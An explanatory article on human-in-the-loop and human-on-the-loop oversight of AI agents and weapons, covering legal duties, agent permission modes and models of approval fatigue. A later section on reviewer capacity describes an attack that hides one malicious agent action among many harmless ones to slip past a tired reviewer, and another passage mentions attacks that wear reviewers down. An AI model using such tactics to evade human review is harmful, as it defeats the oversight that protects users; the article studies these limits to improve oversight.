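# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop operation of AI systems, and how operator habits weaken designed oversight

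## What the two modes are and how a mode gets set

Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop are two ways to keep a person in control of an automated system. In human-in-the-loop operation, the system cannot carry out an action until a person has made a decision, usually to approve it. In human-on-the-loop operation, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop or correct it. The terms have long been used in the debate about autonomous weapons. They now also apply to everyday software, especially AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out a series of steps on a computer.

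Suppose a coding agent, which edits files and runs commands in a programmer's project, is about to delete a directory called `build-old`. With the human in the loop, the agent stops and shows an approval prompt, which asks the user to confirm or refuse that one action. If the user is at lunch, the work is delayed but the directory is still there. With the human on the loop, the agent deletes the directory and continues unless the user notices the command on the screen and presses a key to interrupt in time, so a user at lunch may lose the directory. The approval prompt doesn't protect the directory either if the user clicks "yes" without reading it.

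### Where the terms come from

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed ten levels of automation, from full human control to full computer control, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people operate underwater vehicles from a distance. Levels 5 and 6 matter most here. In the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, the computer at level 5 "executes that suggestion if the human approves", and at level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". For `build-old`, level 5 is the approval prompt and level 6 is a countdown with a cancel button.

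In 1983, the US National Research Council observed in *Research Needs for Human Factors* that automation was creating more and more jobs in which operators had a great deal of responsibility and very little to do.

The US Air Force's 2009 *Air Force UAS Flight Plan*, which covers unmanned aircraft up to 2047, uses the phrase "on the loop". Its planners expected computers to shorten the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting to micro- or nanoseconds, while people would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions. Commanders would set the degree of autonomy for each type of mission, and sometimes for each phase, much as they set rules of engagement for their personnel. The people monitoring could override the system or change its level of autonomy at any moment. But nobody can veto a decision that takes a microsecond, so an override could only affect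 what the aircraft did next. The Air Force replaced the plan with *RPA Vector* in February 2014, but others had already read its sentence about the loop.

*Losing Humanity* (2012), which Human Rights Watch wrote with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argues for a ban on fully autonomous weapons and divides weapons into three types that many later writers use. An in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon does so under the supervision of an operator who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon does so with no human input. The report presents this as a division that people often made already, but adds that an on-the-loop weapon counts as fully autonomous if its supervision is so limited that it is "effectively" out of the loop.

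According to a US Army publication, an operator certified the target for C-RAM, an American system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. The military writer Peter W. Singer, whom Human Rights Watch quotes, said the operator had half a second to override the system and thought few would be willing to challenge it. The operator of Germany's Mantis "only has to monitor" detection and firing, and Human Rights Watch could not establish whether the operator could also override the system or only watch it. South Korea's SGR-1 sentry robot could not fire without a human command, but an engineering journal had reported that it also had an automatic mode, so whether a human was in the loop depended on a setting that someone could change.

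Official vocabulary blurred the line further. In a briefing paper on a Pentagon directive, Human Rights Watch (2013) matched its term "on the loop" to the Pentagon's "human-supervised autonomous weapon system". The Pentagon counted these systems as autonomous weapon systems.

### A gate or a switch

The words "in" and "on" don't settle whether a manager who may overrule a program's hiring recommendation is in the loop or on it. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) decide such cases by asking what would happen without her. A person is in the loop of a decision process if no run of the process can produce an effective output without the person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output by default, but there is a possible run in which the person steps in from outside the main causal chain and prevents, modifies or overrides it. Baum and Laux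 compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. The manager is a gate if the recommendation takes effect only with her signature, and a switch if it takes effect unless she objects. The human changes from a gate to a switch between levels 5 and 6 of the older scale, which is a difference in kind even though the levels are numbered as consecutive steps.

Whether a person is in the loop or on the loop depends on the process being considered. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene. The driver is in the loop for lane changes, on the loop for the route, and able to influence emergency braking only by adjusting thresholds beforehand. A coding agent can also mix modes, for example by asking for approval before it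 accesses the network but not before it edits files.

Within on-the-loop operation, Baum and Laux distinguish three forms of correction by their timing. Synchronous correction happens while the system runs, as when the user watches the terminal and interrupts the deletion. Asynchronous correction happens afterwards, as when the user reads the day's log, finds that `build-old` has gone and changes the settings. That may save the next directory, but `build-old` can be restored only if there is a copy. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month action research study, examines a system of this kind, which people review periodically. Anticipatory correction happens before the session starts, as when the user writes a rule that forbids the agent to delete directories. Baum and Laux count such a rule as correction, rather than just part of the design, only if the person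 can inspect how the system behaves and revise the rule in response. They expect this form to remain workable where agents act too fast for the other two. However, a rule against deleting does not stop an agent from overwriting the same files.

Baum and Laux seem to leave one boundary case unsettled, in which a person reviews decisions in batches and the organisation releases them only after the review. They call this synchronous correction with a delay, which puts the human on the loop, but they also hold that a mandatory sign-off is always a gate. The two statements are consistent only if the batch goes out by default once the review period ends. If it waits for a signature, the reviewer is in the loop.

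Baum and Laux also claim, more contentiously, that human oversight in the full sense is a form of on-the-loop operation. They define an overseer as someone systematically prepared and positioned to monitor operations and to intervene so as to reduce the risks substantially. It is hard to dispute that a person who must click "approve" for every decision, and does so without judgement, oversees nothing, even though the work cannot proceed without them. But a person who reads each prompt with care does check the machine in the ordinary sense. Baum and Laux accommodate this case by saying that one person can be both in the loop and an overseer. They warn that the two roles conflict, because whoever has to act for the work to proceed is part of the operation that needs watching. They suggest placing an independent reviewer at another level of the organisation, or building in comparisons that reveal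 disagreement, but a programmer working alone with a coding agent usually has neither.

Human-factors researchers also use "loop" to mean control of the process itself. Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, class supervisory control and monitoring as out-of-the-loop performance, and they list accepting or rejecting a computer's actions among the operator's tasks. The user who approves the deletion of `build-old` is therefore in the loop by the causal definition but out of it by theirs. The causal definition is better for judging what a system can do without a person, but Kaber and Endsley's usage is a reminder that an approver did not do the work and may know little about it.

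### Designed mode and mode in use

The designed mode is the one that a specification, default setting or rule prescribes. Some of these rules come from legal duties of oversight. The mode in use is the one in which people actually run the system, given their settings and habits. The two can come to differ when manufacturers change the defaults or when users change their settings or habits.

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has used both modes as its default. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described a default under which users approved commands and file changes before they happened. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that from 14 August, new sessions on several paid plans start in "auto mode", in which a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions and blocks those that look destructive or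 irreversible. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the approval prompts return. One reason Anthropic gave for the change was that manual review "can become habitual". Users on those plans who had never chosen a mode went from in the loop to on the loop when they started a new session. The mode with prompts is now called Manual, but its value in the configuration files is still `default`.

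According to Anthropic's documentation, a session's mode is set by an option typed at the start, or failing that by a user, project or organisation settings file, or otherwise by the built-in default. During a session, the user can cycle through the modes with a key combination. Answering an approval prompt about one action can also set the mode for the rest of the session. The prompt for a shell command may offer "Yes, and switch to auto mode", and one of the options for approving a plan also stops the prompts for the steps that follow.

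Users can't always tell from a mode's name which actions run without a prompt. Anthropic recommends "accept edits" to people who prefer to review changes afterwards, for instance in a list of differences between versions. In that mode, `rm`, the command that deletes files, also runs without a prompt inside the working directory. The list includes a deleted file only if version control was tracking it, and programmers commonly leave build directories untracked.

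Four steps lead from the strictest of these settings to the loosest. At the first step, the user works in Manual mode. When the prompt for `build-old` appears, she reads the path, checks that nothing depends on the directory, and approves, so the mode in use matches the designed mode.

At the second step she has answered dozens of harmless prompts and now approves each one as soon as it appears. Nothing has changed by Baum and Laux's definition, since the agent still cannot proceed without her. The status bar still shows "manual mode on", and a log would record a human approval for every command. But she no longer checks what the agent is about to delete. If the path in the prompt were `src`, the directory with the source code, she would approve it just as fast.

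At the third step she chooses "don't ask again", and the software stores an allow rule. According to Anthropic's guide for developers, commands that match the rule then run without a prompt. The label changes on paper only for those commands, and only as a line in a settings file; the session is still in Manual mode. For those commands she is now on the loop, provided that she watches. She has also decided in advance what the agent may do, possibly without seeing it as a decision. How much control she has given up depends on the breadth of the rule, which may cover a single command or every command the agent can type.

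The fourth step turns the prompts off altogether with Anthropic's `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option. The label now changes for the whole session, and the status bar shows "bypass permissions on". Rules that forbid an action still block it, and by default the software still stops at a few catastrophic commands, such as one that would erase the user's home directory, but the deletion of `build-old` goes through. The user is on the loop if she is following the terminal and out of the loop if she is in another window, whatever the designed mode.

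An auditor who had only the settings to go by would date the loss of control to the third step or the fourth, one or two steps too late. The log of approvals would not help much either. The approval rate is the share of prompts that people approve, whether or not they read them; the catch rate is the share of wrong or dangerous proposals that the reviewer refuses or corrects. Let *w* be the share of proposals that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of sound proposals that the reviewer refuses. Then

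approval rate = 1 − *wc* − (1 − *w*)*f*.

Suppose one proposal in a hundred is wrong. A perfect reviewer (*c* = 1, *f* = 0) approves 99% of proposals. A reviewer who refuses one in a hundred at random (*c* = *f* = 0.01) also approves 99%, but catches only 1% of the wrong ones. Telling the two reviewers apart requires knowing which proposals were wrong, so researchers usually insert planted errors, which are items they know to be wrong or dangerous.

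Psychologists and engineers have several names for what happens to the user between the first step and the second. Habituation is the weakening of her response to the same signal when it keeps recurring without consequence, as when she no longer looks up at the fortieth prompt. Approval fatigue is the decline in her attention to approval prompts from the burden of answering so many. The two usually occur together.

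Automation bias means accepting a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, so the machine's errors go uncaught. For example, an agent lists `build-old` as unused, and the user accepts this without checking. Human Rights Watch quotes a narrower definition, in which people trust a system despite evidence that it is wrong. A user who never looked at the path has no such evidence, so the wider definition fits approval prompts better. Complacency means too little monitoring of a system that has worked well so far. It is a particular risk for a supervisor on the loop, who has no prompt to answer and may look away.

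Situation awareness is knowing what the system is doing, why, and what will happen next. A user can have full power to intervene and still lack this awareness. If she returns to the terminal after twenty minutes and finds the agent deleting directories, she can stop it at once, but she has to work out what it has been doing since she left before she can decide whether she should.

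## What laws and product specifications ask of the human

The power to stop a system is only one of the abilities that an overseer needs under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates artificial intelligence across the European Union. The article covers "high-risk" systems, such as programs that rank job applicants, score people's creditworthiness or recognise faces from a distance. A coding agent that tidies a programmer's own files would not normally be one of them. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system, has to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the overseer to:

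- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the vendor of a program that ranks job applicants to give the recruiter using it the means to understand a ranking and overturn it. The article doesn't specify whether the ranking waits for her approval or takes effect unless she objects, so she may be in the loop or on it. It requires prior human confirmation only for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of camera footage. Nobody may act on such a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or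 national law can lift the two-person requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities.

The item on automation bias requires only awareness. The recruiter may know that people rely too much on rankings and still accept the fortieth one without reading it. In experiments, reviewers miss errors that researchers have planted.

Article 26 also requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Support could well include enough time to read each case, but the Act sets no minimum time. It also does not require anyone to measure how many errors the overseer catches, although Article 15 requires providers to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

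These duties do not apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists by purpose, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

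### When a human signature counts

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives companies a reason to put a person in the loop. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way, as the refusal of a loan does. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

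Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 warn companies against escaping the rule by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee signs each decision but routinely applies the computer's result without any real influence on it, the decision still counts as solely automated. A reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. On this reading, the user who approves each prompt as soon as it appears would not count as human involvement, even though the system waits for her approval.

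In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended the rule to a case in which the person and the machine belonged to different companies. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and it gave her only a general outline. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The judges also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from the one company able to give it.

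The SCHUFA test depends on how much the machine's output influences the result, which an outsider can partly reconstruct from records of scores and refusals. The Court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. The test is less useful for telling whether anyone paid attention because, like an approval rate, it cannot distinguish a diligent loan officer from one who never opens the file if the scores are usually right.

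The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with a more permissive scheme. Companies may generally make significant decisions by machine if they provide safeguards, including information about the decision and a way to obtain human intervention. Tighter limits apply where sensitive data are involved. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, which makes the quality of that involvement part of the legal test. It does not define "meaningful", but organisations must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, and the government can specify by regulation what counts.

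### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, also sets a standard that depends on context. It requires weapon designs to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government white paper had called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning could differ between weapons and even between functions of the same weapon.

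The directive's definitions are more exact. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. This is human-in-the-loop operation, though one decision may cover many engagements, because a particular flotilla of enemy vessels counts as a specific group. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself, but its operator must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". That phrase is the closest the directive comes to specifying time. It defines the operator's deadline by the level of damage and does not state how many seconds a person needs to understand what is happening.

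Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Before fielding, the officials must verify that the controls, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgment. This is a stronger requirement than anything in Article 14, because someone has to show that the arrangement works with people in it. But the directive sets no pass mark for operators, such as a share of wrong targets they must reject. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks are exempt from the senior review if they fire only at materiel, such as incoming rockets. The exemption is practical, since a missed rocket may kill the people on the base, but it removes the most senior check where supervision is weakest, because these operators have the least time to object.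 The general duties to test the system and train its operators still apply.

The directive also addresses differences between how a weapon is designed to operate and how it is used, which the AI Act and the GDPR leave largely to the organisation. Military departments must certify that operators have been trained. Commanders must use a weapon in line with its design, testing and approval, and need specific approval to use an exempt weapon outside its exempt uses. If a weapon has both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, the autonomous mode can bring it under senior review, so a setting like the one on South Korea's SGR-1 could trigger review even if nobody intended to switch it on. For weapons under review, officials must also check that monitoring will detect changes in use that could lead to failures, which the directive defines to include human error and faulty interaction between people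 and machines. The directive excludes autonomous cyber capabilities.

The directive's text may change. According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the memorandum as calling for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", a standard a weapon could meet without giving its operator time to think.

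Targeting doctrine had already shifted by then. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon approved a revision in April without announcing it. The revision describes current practice as "human in the loop" and future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg News that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements are compatible if the official was describing the present and the doctrine was describing a future option.

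### How agent platforms set the mode

For software agents, the platform's maker usually specifies where a person takes part. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe several of these designs in a companion to the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities in AI safety. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, has two forms of human validation. With user confirmation, the person approves or refuses a proposed action. With return of control, the person can change the action's parameters or add information before it runs. For example, a user asked to confirm the deletion of `build-old` can only say yes or no. Under return of control, she could correct the path, which at least gives her a reason to read it, though she could also send it back unchanged.

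LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, offers a similar choice in a single prompt. The person can approve, edit or reject each call the agent makes to an outside tool, under a policy the developer configures. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, combined both modes. It asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. The mode could therefore change during a task, such as when the agent moved from a shop's website to the user's inbox.

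Having a person approve every action is already proving hard to sustain. Bengio and colleagues report that Perplexity and Anthropic both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in their replies to a consultation by NIST, the US standards institute. Google DeepMind's researchers expect attacks that deliberately wear reviewers down or show them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action.

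Microsoft argued in the same consultation that agents should escalate only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person. The reviewer then stops a share *e* × *c* of all wrong actions, where *e* is the share of wrong actions that the system escalates and *c* is the share of those that the reviewer catches. Suppose that a user who must approve everything (*e* = 1) catches 20% of wrong actions, and that with fewer prompts she catches 60% of those she is shown. If the system escalates half of the wrong actions, she now stops 30% of them all, which is an improvement. If it escalates only a quarter, she stops 15%, which is worse than before even though her catch rate has tripled. An agent that is confidently wrong about a routine-looking command may never trigger the escalation rule, so Microsoft's case needs evidence about the rule as well as about the reviewer.

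Bengio and colleagues also cite Singapore's governance framework for agents, which lists four triggers for human approval: high stakes, irreversibility, unusual behaviour and boundaries set by the user. They recommend graduated autonomy, in which a deployer relaxes approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. If the deployer counted a reviewer's refusals as the agent's errors, a reviewer who approved everything would make the agent look more reliable than it is. The deployer therefore needs some independent check of which actions were wrong.

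The table compares what the main texts specify about the person.

| Text | Presence | Powers | Time | Training | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | An overseer; two verifiers for remote biometric identification | Disregard, override, reverse, stop | None stated | "Necessary" training and competence | None for the person |
| GDPR, Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | A reviewer with real influence, or human intervention on request | Change the decision | None stated | Competence | None |
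| UK GDPR after the 2025 Act | "Meaningful" involvement, or human intervention on request | Left open | None stated | None stated | None |
| Department of Defense, Directive 3000.09 | An operator who selects targets or supervises | Select targets, or end engagements | Before "unacceptable levels of damage" | Certified | Demonstration for weapons under senior review, without a pass mark |
| Agent platforms in Bengio and colleagues | A user at certain actions or sites | Approve or refuse; on some, edit | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |

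### Whether people can do what the rules assume

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green sorted 41 policies into three approaches: restricting solely automated decisions, requiring that officials keep discretion over the outcome, and requiring that human input be meaningful. Green thinks such mandates are fundamentally mistaken because they all assume that people can oversee an algorithm effectively, and he argues that the evidence is against this. People defer to bad advice, override good advice, and do not reliably tell the two apart.

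His second objection, which follows from the first, is that a reviewer who can't do the job still makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt, and when it does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame her. The Pentagon's new software rules can assign responsibility in this way. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, a human has had to review and approve AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functions since 8 September 2026. Reviewers have to look for "subtle bugs", among many other things, and developers remain fully accountable for the code. The rule is sensible if reviewers can find subtle bugs as fast as the AI produces code, but if they can't, it mostly determines whom to blame.

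Green would shift the burden to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and show empirically that the proposed form of oversight works, and the public would then have to review and approve the case. This requirement answers his objection, but it is demanding. An agency may have no evidence about its own staff until it runs a trial, and a result from one office may not hold in another with twice the caseload.

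Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, cite Green's survey and share much of his diagnosis, but they decline to argue for or against giving decisions to machines. They disagree among themselves about how good people and algorithms are. They criticize what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old engineering acronym for lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for an algorithm's weakness and expect to get the best of both, overlooking that a system of people and machines has faults of its own. For example, a recruiter who would judge an application well by herself may judge it badly after seeing a ranking.

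Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to regulate the whole system, including its design and the organisation around it, as regulators already do with railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. They also want lawmakers to state the human's role, and they distinguish nine. A person may correct errors, take over in an emergency, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of those it affects, bear responsibility for it, stand in for human values, slow the process down, keep a job in human hands, or connect the system to its users.

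What counts as failure depends on which role on the list the human has. A reviewer who is there to correct errors fails if she catches few of them. If she is there to slow the process down, she may succeed even while approving everything, provided that the delay gives someone else time to object. Green's evidence applies most strongly to the corrective role, and an agency could try to evade it by announcing a different one. The role of bearing responsibility is the most open to abuse, since an agency can assign it to someone who has no practical way to prevent the harm.

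Crootof and colleagues used the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of how not to regulate such systems. The final Act improves on the draft in one way, by moving the deployer's duty to appoint competent and trained people from the preamble into Article 26. Article 14 still gives the aim of oversight as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which could describe several of the nine roles at once. For the recruiter, regulating the whole system would mean deciding whether she is there to correct the ranking or to hear applicants who contest it. If her role is to correct it, her employer would have to limit how many rankings she handles in an hour and find out how many bad ones she catches.

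## Theory: why repeated approval turns into habit

The worry that automation can undermine the people who check it is much older than AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) looked at industrial process plants, where designers automated whatever they could and usually left the operator to monitor the automatic control and take over when it failed. Bainbridge argued that automation removes the conditions a person needs to do either job.

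Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. An expert who has only watched for a long time may have become a novice again, and has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job is harder than usual. The operator also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm doesn't have that time.

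Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes made operators keep a log to force them to look, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, an operator can click "approve" on a prompt without reading it.

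Bainbridge saw a deeper problem in asking operators to check the decisions of a computer that was installed because it decides faster and better than they do. She called this an "impossible task". Her final irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

People who take over a system after supervising it run it less well than people who have been running it themselves. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. The supervisors may have lost skill, situation awareness or both. A user can recover awareness by studying what an agent has done in the last hour, but rebuilding skill takes practice.

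Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, turn Bainbridge's argument into an economic model. An organisation with an automated checker decides how much practice to pay for so that its staff can find errors themselves. The better the checker, the less extra human skill adds while the checker is working, so the organisation pays for less practice. In their simulation, staff with the weakest checker detect 86.8% of errors while it works and 75.0% when it first fails. With the strongest checker, the figures are 99.3% and 21.5%.

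The managers in this model foresee the loss of skill and accept it, so they are not complacent. Over a long run that includes both working and failed periods, the organisation with the strongest checker misses fewer errors overall, 8.8% against 15.0%. Letting the human backup lose skill can therefore be reasonable on average but still a bad choice for an organisation that has promised its regulator a competent human fallback.

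### Whether reading a prompt pays

Someone who answers approval prompts may have all the skill she needs and still not read them. Reading a prompt pays only if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the action is dangerous, *d* the chance that reading reveals the danger, *L* the loss she avoids by refusing, and *c* the cost of reading. (Here *c* is a cost, not the catch rate.)

Suppose, for illustration, that one action in a thousand is dangerous, that reading a prompt takes 15 seconds and reveals the danger nine times out of ten, and that a dangerous action takes two hours (7,200 seconds) to repair. Reading then avoids an average of about 6.5 seconds of repair per prompt (0.001 × 0.9 × 7,200). Because reading takes 15 seconds, skipping it saves time on average. Over a thousand prompts, a user who read every one would spend more than four hours to avoid less than two hours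 of expected repairs.

Suppose a filter automatically approves 95% of the safe actions and passes every dangerous one to the user. About 51 of the thousand prompts remain, and one of them is dangerous, so *p* rises to about 0.02. Reading now saves about 127 seconds per prompt, and she can read all of them in 13 minutes. Only the mix of prompts has changed, not her character or her tools for reading. A real filter will miss some of the dangerous actions.

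The filter doesn't help much if the prompts don't show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 analysis of 290 incident reports, found 31 in which the approval prompt was uninformative because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. A prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. If *d* drops from 0.9 to 0.1, reading saves only 14 seconds per prompt even behind the filter, which is less time than reading takes. Designers can raise *d*. In the experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from giving reviewers the relevant evidence at all.

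Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, made a similar argument about passwords and certificate warnings. Herley held that people who ignore security advice, though often called lazy, are rational because following it would burden them far more than the attacks would. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies the same reasoning to programmers who skim an agent's changes, and cites an experiment in which people engaged more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more noticeable. On this view, telling reviewers to be more careful "treats attention as a personality trait".

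Whether reading is worthwhile also depends on who bears the loss. If the user bears only a share of *L*, she will count only that share. Even with the filter, once her share falls below about 12%, reading takes her more time than it saves, so skipping is rational for her even though it leaves others worse off. This might be true of a contractor who will have left before the client's system breaks. Or suppose that a bad action would set her back two hours and her customers a hundred. Without any filter, reading would save about 330 seconds per prompt for everyone together, but still only 6.5 for her.

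An employer can increase an operator's share of the harm from errors by holding her responsible for them, but a quota that punishes slow work also penalises her for taking time to read. An organisation's own share of the harm similarly affects how much skill it chooses to maintain. In Gan and Gan's simulation with a middling checker, staff detect 50% of errors when the checker first fails if their organisation bears all the harm, but 23% if it bears only 30% of the harm.

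The formula treats each prompt as separate, although an agent's later actions often build on its earlier ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) accounts for this in a conceptual model where the expected harm per unreviewed action rises with the share of actions left unreviewed. Reviewing some actions can then be worthwhile even when the average action isn't worth checking, whereas without this effect the best policy is to review everything or nothing. In the book's example, where the harm per action starts at a third of the cost of reviewing it, the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions.

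### From a calculation to a habit

Hardly anyone does this calculation at the prompt. The user's evidence is a growing record of harmless actions. Suppose she starts with no idea of *p* and treats every value as equally likely. By Laplace's rule of succession, after *n* harmless actions she should put the chance that the next is dangerous at 1/(*n* + 2). With the original numbers, reading is no longer worthwhile when that chance falls below 1 in 432, so after 431 harmless actions she has good reason to stop reading. If the true rate of dangerous actions is one in a thousand, about 65% of users will reach that point without seeing one.

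What she has learned about her agent so far is true, but her behaviour becomes a problem if it stays the same when the stakes change. Suppose she gives the agent access to a production database, where a mistake would take two hundred hours to repair instead of two. Reading a prompt now saves 648 seconds on average, so a user who redid the calculation would start reading again. A user with a habit responds to the look of the prompt, which hasn't changed. The calculation explains why she stopped reading but not why she doesn't start again, which habituation would explain.

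### Attention as a limited stock

The calculation above also assumes that reading a prompt is equally effective every time. If attention declines as prompts accumulate, each prompt has the further drawback of leaving less attention for later ones.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a simple curve. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity *C*. After that her reliability falls by two percentage points with each further prompt, until it reaches a floor of 20%:

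reliability at prompt *n* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

With *C* = 25 and dangerous actions spread evenly among a hundred, a reviewer who sees all hundred catches about 56% of the dangerous ones. If a filter shows her only 40 actions, she catches 94% of the dangerous ones among them. If those 40 include four-fifths of the dangerous actions, she stops about 75% of all the dangerous actions, more than when she reviews all hundred. If the filter picks the 40 at random, they include only two-fifths of the dangerous actions, and she stops 38%. Cutting the number of prompts to 40 helps here only if the filter can tell dangerous actions from safe ones well enough to pass on at least about 60% of the dangerous ones.

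Turan ran the model on 125 actions that a coding agent might take, chosen to be difficult. Fixed rules settled some of them. A language model scored the risk of the rest, and those that scored above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer. The table gives the results for three capacities.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are escalated |
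|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the same curve by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. With a capacity of 25 and a policy that escalates 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions are enough to get the malicious one past the simulated reviewer 40% of the time. If the policy escalates only 26% of routine actions, the attack fails until the attacker sends about 100 harmless ones.

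Turan didn't test any people. The labels are one author's judgments, the fatigue curve is an assumption, and the finding that escalating everything does worse follows from that assumption, as Turan acknowledges. The shares in the table are also a poor guide for choosing settings, because 83 of the 125 actions in Turan's set needed approval or blocking, so the best policy was bound to escalate a large share. A programmer whose agent does something dangerous once in a thousand actions would need a very different threshold.

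Turan takes the idea of a tiring reviewer from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026). In that paper, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues trained a system to divide cases between an AI and a human expert according to how many the expert had already handled. Their expert is also simulated, but warms up before tiring. In one version, accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100%, and then declines towards 70%. A warm-up would be a reason not to give a reviewer only a handful of cases. Bainbridge's argument supports the same conclusion, since a reviewer who gets one prompt a week is in much the same position as the operator watching a dial that never moves.

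### The supervisor's deadline

A person on the loop has no prompts to skip, but she does have a deadline. She can prevent a harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible.

Suppose a user looks at the terminal every ten minutes while her agent works. The agent can delete `build-old` in less than a second, so a faster way to interrupt it would not help. If the agent instead moved the directory to a trash folder that empties after a day, she would have a day to notice. With an approval prompt, the agent waits for her answer, so she has no deadline, but she has to recognize every prompt worth reading.

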